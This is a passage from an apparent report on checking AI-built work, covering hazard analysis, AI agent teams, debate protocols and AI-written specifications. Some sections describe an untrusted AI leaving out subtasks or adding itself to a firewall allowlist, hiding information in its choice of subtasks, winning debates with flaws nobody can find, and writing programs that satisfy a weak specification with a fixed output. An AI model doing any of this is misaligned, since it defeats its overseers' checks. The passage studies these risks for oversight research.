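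Leveson's method for finding hazards, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), has four steps. A small chemical reactor can illustrate them. A computer opens one valve to add a catalyst and another to supply cooling water, and an operator starts and stops the process.

The loss is injury to people nearby. The hazard is that the reactor gets hotter than 150 degrees, and the matching constraint is that it must stay below 150 degrees.

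A drawing of who controls what shows the operator sending commands to the computer, the computer sending commands to the valves, and measurements traveling back up. It may already reveal a gap, such as the lack of a sensor to confirm that the water is flowing.

**Find the dangerous commands.** For each command, analysts consider four possibilities. This table does so for "open the water valve":

| What could happen | Result |
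|---|---|
| The computer doesn't give the command | The catalyst reacts without cooling |
| The computer gives the command | No danger |
| The command comes too late | The catalyst starts to react before the water flows |
| The water stops too soon | The reaction continues without cooling |

**The next step is to work out how each could come about.** Suppose the programmers were told that whenever something in the plant goes wrong, the computer should leave every valve as it is and sound an alarm. The computer adds the catalyst, and then a sensor reports low oil in a gearbox before the water valve opens. The computer sounds the alarm and leaves the water off, as its specification requires, and the reactor overheats. Trevor Kletz, a British expert on chemical safety, described a real accident that happened this way.

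The engineers can now replace the instruction with a better one: after any fault, close the catalyst valve and open the water valve. They can also prove that the program obeys it. STPA therefore complements certificates by supplying specifications worth proving.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they developed and teach the method, and for evidence they refer readers to presentations at workshops devoted to it, so independent trials would be more convincing. No checker can confirm that a list of hazards is complete, and analysts still have to think of the hazards themselves.

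### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident, though perhaps rarely, no matter how thoroughly they are analysed. He argued that this is true of any system with two features. The first is *complex interactions*, which means the parts can affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee or see happening. The second is *tight coupling*, which means one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more interactions. Organisations also face a dilemma, because complex interactions call for operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control.

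Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to escape this dilemma, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called them *high-reliability organisations*. Crews trained constantly and investigated small mistakes before they grew. Whoever knew most about the immediate problem had authority over it, so even a junior sailor could stop flight operations.

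Neither side can easily prove its case. If an organisation has one major accident every ten years on average, it still has a 5% chance of getting through 30 years without one, so a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. No safe period can refute Perrow's claim either, because he set no deadline. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, some of them caused by safety measures, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Leveson and three colleagues objected in 2009 that both theories confuse reliability with safety.

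Perrow's idea of coupling is useful even to people who reject his pessimism. A company that receives a certified chip design can spend a month looking for unexpected interactions before manufacturing it. Power grid controllers affect one another within seconds, so their designers have to find dangerous interactions in advance.

### Telephone features and medicines

Telephone engineers ran into a mild form of this problem when they began adding features to ordinary calls. Suppose Ann blocks all calls from her home phone to Carl's number, and Beth forwards her own calls to Carl. Ann's son calls Beth from the home phone and reaches Carl. Both features worked as designed, because he never dialled Carl's number and Beth's calls were forwarded as she had asked. Engineers can't tell which feature should take priority until somebody decides whether Ann wanted to block a number or a person.

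Checking every combination becomes impractical as features are added. A network with 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Software can search these for conflicts, but only if engineers have specified what each feature is for as well as what it does.

Medicines can also be dangerous in combination. Terfenadine was a popular hay fever drug, and ketoconazole treats fungal infections. The liver normally breaks terfenadine down so fast that little of it reaches the heart. Ketoconazole blocks the enzyme responsible, so terfenadine builds up and can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. In the language of contracts, terfenadine was safe assuming this enzyme worked, and ketoconazole violated that assumption. Nobody had written the assumption down, and doctors learned of it around 1990 from patients who fell ill. The maker stopped selling terfenadine in the United States in 1998.

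### Teams of AI agents

If a project gives its subtasks to AI agents, the agents can also interact badly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

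No program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A single agent had to make this trade-off itself, while in the team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different agent. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

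Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but only 16% of the gap in the news task, where the effect could have been due to chance. The researchers observed the behaviours but didn't control them, so even the sepsis result doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

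Averaged over the five models, these changes raised the share of sepsis cases caught:

| Change to the team | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 13 (could be chance) |
| A document setting out safety requirements for the whole program | 15 |
| One agent with responsibility for the whole program's safety and power to change any module | 26 |
| The document and the safety lead together | 32 |
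| Replacing the team with a single agent | 24 |

Having agents review one another's modules didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. In the news task, the document and the lead together closed about two-thirds of the gap. The experiments used only Claude models, so other companies' agents might respond differently.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different person to serve. They ran 77 scenarios in which these people shared something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and compared the teams with a single coordinator acting for everyone. When the people served were researchers sharing a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. More agents also stayed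 idle in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen.

The best remedy depended on the setting. With the computing budget, a team lead told to put the most valuable jobs first helped, and teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator. In the clinic, firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%.

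A lead made almost no difference when agents placed group orders for food or travel. One user in each group had a special request, which that user's agent nearly always passed on, but the agent placing the order often hadn't received the message yet. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders and found that 46% succeeded on a second try without any changes. When the software blocked each order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. A rule like that is much easier to formalise than "take responsibility for the whole", and a designer could prove that the software follows it.

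Agents can also fail together by drawing the same sensible conclusion. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could each send a job to service A, which had room for six, or service B, which had room for two. The agents knew that A had just completed a job but didn't know its capacity. When all nine chose A, six jobs finished and B went unused, although the two services could have completed eight.

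### Putting harmless answers to harmful use

Somebody could also combine parts to cause harm on purpose, which the agents in these experiments weren't trying to do. A user might assemble harmless-looking answers into something harmful, or an untrusted AI might spread something harmful across several of its answers, much as the two XOR outputs reveal a secret only together. Checks on single requests can miss this because each answer may be acceptable by itself. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, which showed that people can misuse a combination of models for tasks that neither model does reliably alone, even if each model is safe.

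A project team that doesn't trust its AI can analyse the finished product for hazards before using it. STPA suits this because it starts from the losses to be prevented and doesn't assume that correct parts make a safe whole. The analysis is harder when an adversary may have designed the interaction between the parts, because the adversary can look for whatever the analysts are likely to overlook. It also doesn't protect against a malicious user, who won't submit the finished product for analysis.

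Limits on requests can help against both. The owners of a project can fix the list of questions in advance, as Alice did with her theorems, so that neither the AI nor a single employee can steer the project towards something else. A company that offers AI to the public can refuse whole categories of request. But harmful and useful projects share many parts, so limits strict enough to prevent every harmful combination would also block much ordinary work.

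Reviewers can also examine many answers together. They can't try every combination, because 1,000 answers contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. It is more practical to start with a short list of serious harms and look for answers that would contribute to one of them. This requires keeping records of what people asked, which reduces their privacy, and it produces false alarms. If one user in a million is malicious and the review wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand, it will flag about 1,000 innocent people for every malicious one. Someone therefore has to investigate each case before acting.

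## Who should choose the subtasks when an AI solves them?

Project owners who fix the list of subtasks in advance have to think of every subtask that matters. For a large project, they may want the AI to choose the subtasks instead. But the AI's choices can change the outcome even if it solves every subtask correctly.

### Correct answers to an incomplete list

Suppose a firm asks an AI for a secure network. The AI splits the job into three subtasks: prove that the login protocol never accepts a wrong password, that the encryption protocol reveals nothing to an eavesdropper, and that the firewall blocks every connection not on an approved list. It returns three proofs, and a proof checker accepts them all. But the firm's help desk resets passwords for anyone who phones and gives an employee's name and date of birth. An intruder finds both online, calls the help desk and logs in with the new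 password.

Suppose the yearly chance of a break-in was 1% through the protocols, 2% through the firewall and 12% through the telephone. If these risks are independent, the total was about 14.6%, and the three proofs cut it to 12%. Suppose also that requiring the help desk to call employees back on a number already on file would have cut the telephone risk to 2%. That rule would have brought the total to about 5% without any proof.

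The AI may have left out the help desk innocently. If its developers rewarded it for certificates that the checker accepts, it would have learned to prefer subtasks whose solutions it can prove correct. An AI that wanted access to the network later could leave out the help desk on purpose. It could also write the specifications to its advantage. The firewall proof shows that only approved connections get through, but if the AI drew up the approved list, it could have included a connection for its own use.

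Choosing subtasks also lets an AI communicate more than a yes-or-no check does. There are about 850 million ways to pick ten subtasks from 40 plausible ones, so the choice can carry nearly 30 bits of information. The provability oracle avoided this because people chose the theorems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a similar concern that an AI arguing in front of a judge can stay honest and within the rules while using the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't.

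### Four ways to share the choice

| Who chooses | What people have to understand | How telephone resets could be missed |
|---|---|---|
| People | The network and the ways to attack it, well enough to list every subtask | Nobody thinks of them |
| The AI proposes and people approve | Why the proposed subtasks would be enough | Reviewers check the items on the list and don't notice a missing one |
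| The AI, under a fixed root statement | The root statement and every definition it uses | The statement describes only the computers |
| Several AIs propose and criticise | Each disputed point, well enough to settle it | Every AI leaves them out |

An AI has the least opportunity to influence the project when people choose the subtasks, but people may not be able to choose them well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the security of a large computer network as an example of a task that may be "beyond human scale", because one person can't take in enough of it to judge how well an AI is doing.

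Approving a proposal takes less work, but the reviewer sees the project as the AI presents it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments on a similar situation, in which an adviser, either an AI or a person, argues for an answer and a less informed judge decides whether to accept it. When the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than when two debaters argued for opposing answers. With human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

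A fixed root statement gives the strongest protection where one exists. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could choose their lemmas freely because the kernel checked that the lemmas established the theorem. For the network, the root statement might be that no unauthorised person ever receives a customer record. To state this formally, someone has to define "unauthorised" and model everything that can give a person access. The AI has to deal with help desk staff who reset passwords if the model includes them, but it can finish the proof without doing so if the model includes only computers. People therefore still have to understand the model, even though they no longer have to understand the subtasks.

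Competing AIs also make the human's job easier, because a critic needs to find only one omission, and an omission is often easy to confirm once someone points it out. Here, a manager could confirm it by phoning the help desk and asking for a reset. But AIs trained on similar data may miss the same things, just as two brake units can share a faulty library.

A firm can combine these arrangements, for example by fixing a root statement for the computers and asking several AIs what it leaves out.

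### Factored cognition and amplification

Researchers first studied delegated decomposition mainly as a way to train AI on tasks too large for a person to judge. The research organisation Ought called the general idea *factored cognition* and defined it in *Factored Cognition* as breaking sophisticated thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. In 2020 Ought reported experiments in splitting up the evaluation of arguments about film reviews.

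Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*:

1. A person gets a hard question and asks the current AI several easier ones.
2. The person combines the AI's answers into an answer to the hard question.
3. The AI trains to give that combined answer directly.
4. The person uses the improved AI to tackle harder questions.

The way a person splits questions and combines answers implicitly defines the goal, so nobody has to write it down. For example, someone comparing two plans for a public transport system might ask about usefulness, costs and risks. To combine the answers, they must decide how much a cost today matters compared with one in 20 years. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might eventually let a sophisticated AI choose the subquestions too. The AI would then also choose part of the goal.

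"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tests iterated amplification on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The AI learned to solve them almost as fast as with ordinary training. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program written for each problem did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks well.

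### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and at each step they narrow the dispute to a smaller claim, until a person can judge it directly. In a debate about a large program, one AI might claim that a certain function gives a wrong result. The dispute might then narrow to a library the function uses, and finally to which version of that library the company has installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

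In theory, debate lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters face the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which an argument is wrong but neither side can find the flawed step.

Suppose a dishonest debater says that 8,633 is prime and splits this into three claims: the number has no divisor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 92. If all three were true, 8,633 would be prime, because any composite number has a divisor no larger than its square root. The third claim is false because 89 is a divisor, and an honest opponent can easily find that out.

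If the number has 600 digits, the opponent may be unable to find the false claim. Fast tests can show that such a number is composite without finding a divisor, so both debaters know that one of the claims is false, but neither knows which. If there are 1,000 claims and the judge has time to check ten, the judge will miss the false one 99% of the time. The opponent can only say that there must be a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument. The same problem arose in experiments reported in 2020, where people debating physics questions often defended wrong answers with arguments whose flaws their opponents couldn't locate.

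Certificates remove this problem when every step has one, because a program can check all 1,000 claims and the debater can't supply a valid certificate for the false one. The problem remains for steps that people have to judge, including the claim that a list of subtasks is complete.

### What newer debate rules can guarantee

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids obfuscation by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent then points to a faulty step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, and the honest side needs only slightly more computing than it takes to solve the problem. But the full argument may be far too long to write.

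*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back splitting, with two debaters called Alice and Bob. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. A person judges only the last, smallest claim. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate is, provided she correctly said whether it was too high or too low.

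This stops Alice from benefiting from a flaw that neither side can find. If exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being the false one and reject the whole argument without knowing where it fails. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gets little reward.

For the guarantee to hold, an honest Alice must be able to answer all her subclaims correctly. Each split can have only a few parts, because the bound on Bob's computing grows with 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of parts. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion. The argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even if it is correct. The protection against a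 dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how the main theorem in an earlier version defined stability.

A simpler protocol, from Li, Xun and colleagues' *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), gives a guarantee for each individual question. Alice states whether each subclaim is true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 studies of a drug support it, and says that 66 do. If her conclusion is wrong, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so picking one at random exposes her about a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 do, an error about a single study could overturn the result, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance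 of picking that study.

The protocol measures this sensitivity by a number *ρ*, which is about 4 when Alice claims 66 studies and 50 when she claims 50. If the debate goes through *d* levels of splitting, a false claim is caught with probability at least

1/*ρ*ᵈ.

With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the chance of catching the error in one run is 1 in 64, and 293 repetitions would catch it at least 99% of the time. But if the conclusion needs 99 subclaims to all be true, *ρ* is 99, and the chance per run falls to about 1 in 970,000. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if its only way to learn what the human judge thinks is to ask.

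This is a problem for security and safety, because a network is secure only if every way in is closed. Certificates help, since a program can check every part that has one. But the theory also assumes that both sides agree from the start on a rule for combining the answers, and that a person can easily verify that each split is valid. In the firm's case, the mistake was accepting that sound protocols and a sound firewall make a secure network. A debate could still help, because an honest Bob could mention the help desk, but the theorems don't show that he would think of it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out another assumption in this field, that the question belongs to a class whose answers can be certified, and argues that research should focus more on what AIs can learn.

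### Can AI write the specifications?

Even if people choose the subtasks, they may want an AI to turn each one into a formal specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows that even a short request can be ambiguous. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. An AI can write a specification for either meaning and prove that its program meets it, even if the person meant the other one.

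Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, measured how often this step fails. They gave four AI models 400 programming tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each task, the model read a description in ordinary language, wrote a formal specification, and then wrote a program to meet it. A verification tool checked the program against the model's specification. A second tool compared that specification with a hidden list of requirements that people had prepared.

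The researchers also tried two improvements. In one, the model listed the individual requirements before writing the specification. In the other, it used the tool's error messages to repair its program.

| Method | Program meets the model's specification | It does, and the specification covers every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71% | 44% |
| With repair | 80% | 47% |
| With a list of requirements | 66% | 46% |
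| With both | 76% | 49% |

With the direct method, nearly four in ten of the verified programs had a specification that failed to cover some requirement. Repair raised the share of verified programs by nine percentage points, but it raised the share that also had a complete specification by only three, because improving a program doesn't fix an incomplete specification. Listing the requirements made specifications more complete, but fewer programs passed, probably because the specifications were also harder to meet.

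Claude Sonnet 5 did best, scoring about 60% with the direct method and 65.5% with both improvements. When people supplied the specifications, it used the same repair method to write verified programs for 91 of the C tasks and all 300 others. Stronger models have since come out and would probably do better at both jobs. The scores may also be slightly too low, because a specification got zero on any requirement for which the comparison program couldn't interpret it.

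Scoring specifications is itself difficult. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four systems, all based on GPT-5.6 Sol, on 350 Lean tasks from two existing benchmarks. On the larger benchmark, Lean accepted between 85% and 96% of the specifications as well formed, but a well-formed specification can still be for the wrong problem.

Testing specifications on examples can also miss faults. Nair and colleagues wrote a specification that accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but its conditions on the input excluded every case the program was supposed to handle, so any program would meet it. They couldn't measure how often AIs make this mistake. Of the 469 test runs that didn't pass, 357 had errors in the testing software, and the rest didn't clearly show a faulty specification either.

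They also found a mistake in a benchmark's answer key. In the official specification for the area of a triangle, a misplaced condition left the area unconstrained whenever the base wasn't zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the specification would have accepted an area of 999. The AI's specification correctly required 3, but an exact comparison with the official one would have marked it wrong.

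### The person who wants the product

The triangle example can be settled because everyone agrees on the formula for its area, but most products have no such formula. A second specification can be wrong in the same way as the first, and tests are only examples that somebody chose. Lahiri therefore argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct. In the firm's case, no proof can determine how much inconvenience its employees should accept to make password resets safer.

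Researchers have tested a few ways to help people make this judgement. A tool called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. For a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder, and they found the work less mentally demanding. The study was small and used short benchmark problems.

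Deliberately wrong outputs can show whether a specification is too weak. The tester changes each example's correct output and counts how many of the wrong versions the specification rejects. This kind of check exposed several mistakes that experts had missed. For example, they had rated one AI-written specification for the shared-elements problem as "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice, but an empty result always met those conditions.

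Examples can also fill gaps in a specification. Marron (2026) notes in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* that people specifying a sorting program often require the output to be in order but forget to require that it contain the same numbers as the input. Adding the example that 3, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3 makes the intention clear, which is enough for an AI that is trying to help. But an untrusted AI could write a program that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input, which would match the example and meet the specification, so the missing rule still has to be added.

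Even a carefully repaired specification can have gaps. Marron improves the specification of a payment service step by step, adding a spending limit, restrictions on which accounts the service can use, and a rule that larger payments need the user's recorded approval. The final version would still allow the service to make an approved payment twice.

Restating a specification in plain language seems an obvious aid, but Lahiri says researchers have largely not explored it. Listing the requirements first, as in the 400-task experiment, is similar, but only the AI read those lists. A restatement for people would also need checking, because an AI that misunderstood the request could repeat its mistake in a misleading description of the specification.

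A firm could adapt TiCoder's method to choose subtasks. It could ask several AIs for separate lists and have people look first at the items that appear on only some lists. If one list included telephone resets, a manager would only have to decide whether they matter. This would take far less time than reviewing every list, but it couldn't reveal a subtask that all the AIs had left out.

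## How much of a project's value lies in work that cannot be checked?

Certificates cover little of the work of choosing subtasks, approving specifications and joining finished parts. People who call this work "most of the value" may mean any of three quantities, which can differ enormously. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a chip that will earn $300 million:

| Quantity | Invented figure |
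|---|---|
| Share of cost that goes on architecture and integration | $20 million of $100 million, or 20% |
| Share of value that the company would lose without them | All $300 million, or 100% |
| Share of the work that nobody can specify | $8 million of $100 million, or 8% |

If we measure each part's share of a project's value by how much would be lost without it, the shares can add up to far more than the whole. Without architecture and integration, a chip company has only unconnected circuit blocks that nobody will buy, so that work accounts for 100% of the chip's value. Nobody will buy the chip without its memory either, so the memory also accounts for 100%.

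The work that nobody can specify is not the same as architecture and integration. Some integration work can be specified and checked. For example, engineers can specify the data format between two blocks and prove that both follow it. But they can't specify what makes a camera's pictures attractive, even though a single block may produce them.

### Deciding what to build

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, made the best-known case that the uncheckable part dominates. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, such as awkward programming languages, and essential ones, which come from working out what a complex and constantly changing program should do. He predicted that no single technique would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years. Removing all the accidental difficulties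 would achieve that only if they took up more than nine-tenths of the effort, which is the 1 − *f* limit again. He expected proofs to help little because he thought the hardest part of the job was arriving at a complete and consistent specification.

Brooks's rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), based mainly on experience, gave a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. Much of the testing is meant to find mistakes that a proof could rule out, so certificates could cover more than the sixth spent on coding.

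*Architectural Innovation* (1990), by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, showed how good components may not be enough for a company when the architecture changes. It studied makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Early machines pressed a patterned mask against the silicon wafer, while later ones held the mask slightly above it to avoid damage. Both had a mechanism for separating the mask and wafer. The older design needed the gap only while the operator lined them up, but the newer one kept it during printing, so the gap's accuracy affected the image.

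Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of the older machines, carried over much of its old design. When customers complained, it blamed errors in their wafer processing. Its engineers examined a much better machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own. An AI that built Kasper's mechanism to the old specification could have supplied a valid certificate for it. The study covers one industry, and it offers more evidence on what happens when an architecture changes than on the long periods when it doesn't.

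### One weak step

The economist Michael Kremer put a similar idea into a formula in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In a simplified version, each of *n* tasks has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, the share of the product's value that survives that task. A product worth *V* when everything goes perfectly has an expected value of

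*V* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

The $300 million chip has nine component tasks and one integration task. If all ten have a quality of 0.99, the chip is worth about $271 million. If integration quality drops to 0.5, the value falls to $137 million. Certificates that made all nine components perfect would then add only $13 million, while raising integration quality from 0.5 to 0.6 would add $27 million.

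The weak step also lowers the return on improving the other steps. If the nine components start at 0.9 each, making them perfect adds $184 million when integration is perfect, but only $92 million when it is at 0.5. Better components likewise raise the return on improving integration. A ten-point improvement in integration is worth about $12 million with components at 0.9, and $30 million with perfect components. A company that gets cheap certificates for its components therefore has more reason to hire good architects.

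The formula assumes that one bad step damages the whole project, as a bad seal does on a rocket. On a website with 50 separate pages, one bad page may reduce the value by only a fiftieth.

### Does spending on architecture pay?

Work that makes up a small share of a project's cost can have a much larger effect on its outcome. Some of the few data on this come from the systems engineer Eric Honour, who interviewed people about roughly 50 projects for his 2013 thesis on the return on investment in systems engineering. He defined systems engineering to include setting requirements, designing the architecture, integration, verification and technical management. Projects that spent too little on it tended to run over budget and finish late. He estimated that the best level of spending was 14.4% of total cost for a typical project and between 8% and 19% for others. An extra dollar spent on systems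 engineering saved about $3.50 at the median level of spending, and about $7 for projects that spent almost nothing on it.

Honour's study can't show that spending on systems engineering caused the savings. Nobody assigned budgets at random, and well-run companies may both spend more on systems engineering and finish on time for other reasons. Participants also described their projects from memory, and a generous budget is easier to stay within. Honour found no correlation between systems engineering and the technical quality of the product, so his results concern overruns more than value. They also can't be used to estimate how much of the work was impossible to specify, because his definition of systems engineering includes verification.

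### Parts that are nearly independent

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic argument on the other side. Two watchmakers build watches with 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and it falls to pieces if he stops to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If each step has a 1% chance of being interrupted, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per finished watch and Hora about 1,200. Simon's rougher calculation gave an even larger difference.

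Simon thought that most complex systems that last are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are much stronger within parts than between them. Each part behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others, as a room's temperature depends on the average temperature next door. If he was right, a contract between two parts needs to mention only a few quantities, and certificates can cover most of what matters. But weak interactions can add up, as the Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster errors did.

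Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, the same Clark who had studied Kasper, calculated what independent parts are worth in *Design Rules* (2000). Suppose a company redesigns a product, and the change in value follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*. The company keeps the new design only if it is better, so the redesign is worth about 0.4*σ* on average. Now split the product into *n* independent modules, each with standard deviation *σ*/√*n*, and let the company keep or reject each new module separately. The total is

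*n* × 0.4*σ*/√*n* = 0.4*σ*√*n*.

With *σ* = $10 million, redesigning the whole product is worth $4 million, and redesigning nine modules is worth $12 million. The company gains because it can reject a bad new battery and still keep a good new screen.

Their main example was the System/360, the project on which Brooks had learned how hard integration is. IBM's designers fixed the interfaces in advance, so other companies could later sell compatible, improved disk drives. The gain depends on getting those "design rules" right and on being able to test modules separately at a reasonable cost. Certificates can greatly reduce that cost. For example, an AI could propose thousands of faster versions of a circuit, and an equivalence checker could reject every one that behaves differently from the original.

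Kremer's formula multiplies the parts, while Baldwin and Clark's adds them. Adding makes sense when a working product already exists, because if a new module fails, the old one can stay in place. A first version has no old modules to fall back on, so Kremer's model fits it better. Certified parts should therefore be most valuable for improving a working product and least valuable for a new product that nobody has yet put together.

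The case for certificates is stronger for parts that many products share. A verified cryptographic library that costs $20 million and goes into 10,000 products costs $2,000 per product, and experts need to examine its specification only once. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, a missing length check in the library OpenSSL, exposed about half a million web servers. A proof that the code never reads outside its buffers would have ruled out the bug. Studies of single projects miss this benefit because it is spread across thousands of others.

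### Code that passes its tests

Open-source software allows a direct comparison between changes that pass automated tests and changes that maintainers accept. Tests are weaker than certificates because they try only some inputs, but like certificates, they compare code with a standard that a program can apply.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large software projects. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and judged none ready to use. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair each, on tasks that had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type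 problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

Programs can check for some of these faults. They routinely catch bad formatting, but the tests didn't look for it. It is much harder to specify what makes documentation helpful. The 38% figure also came from a basic agent and a model that newer ones have long surpassed.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know who or what had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so much of this judgement is a matter of taste or chance. Even after METR adjusted for that by treating 68% as a perfect score, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style,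 some broke other code, and some failed to fix the problem.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't meet the maintainers' standard, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. METR found signs that test scores were rising faster than acceptance, but the trend disappeared when METR included only the best model of each period.

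Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail. In METR's sample, this happened on one of the 27 issues that maintainers rechecked.

### Whole projects judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses human judges instead of automated tests. It contains 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animated advertisements and product designs, which professionals had already completed in a median of 11.5 hours. Three people compare an AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed scoring lists, but work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

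The best result has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent or model | Projects completed at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

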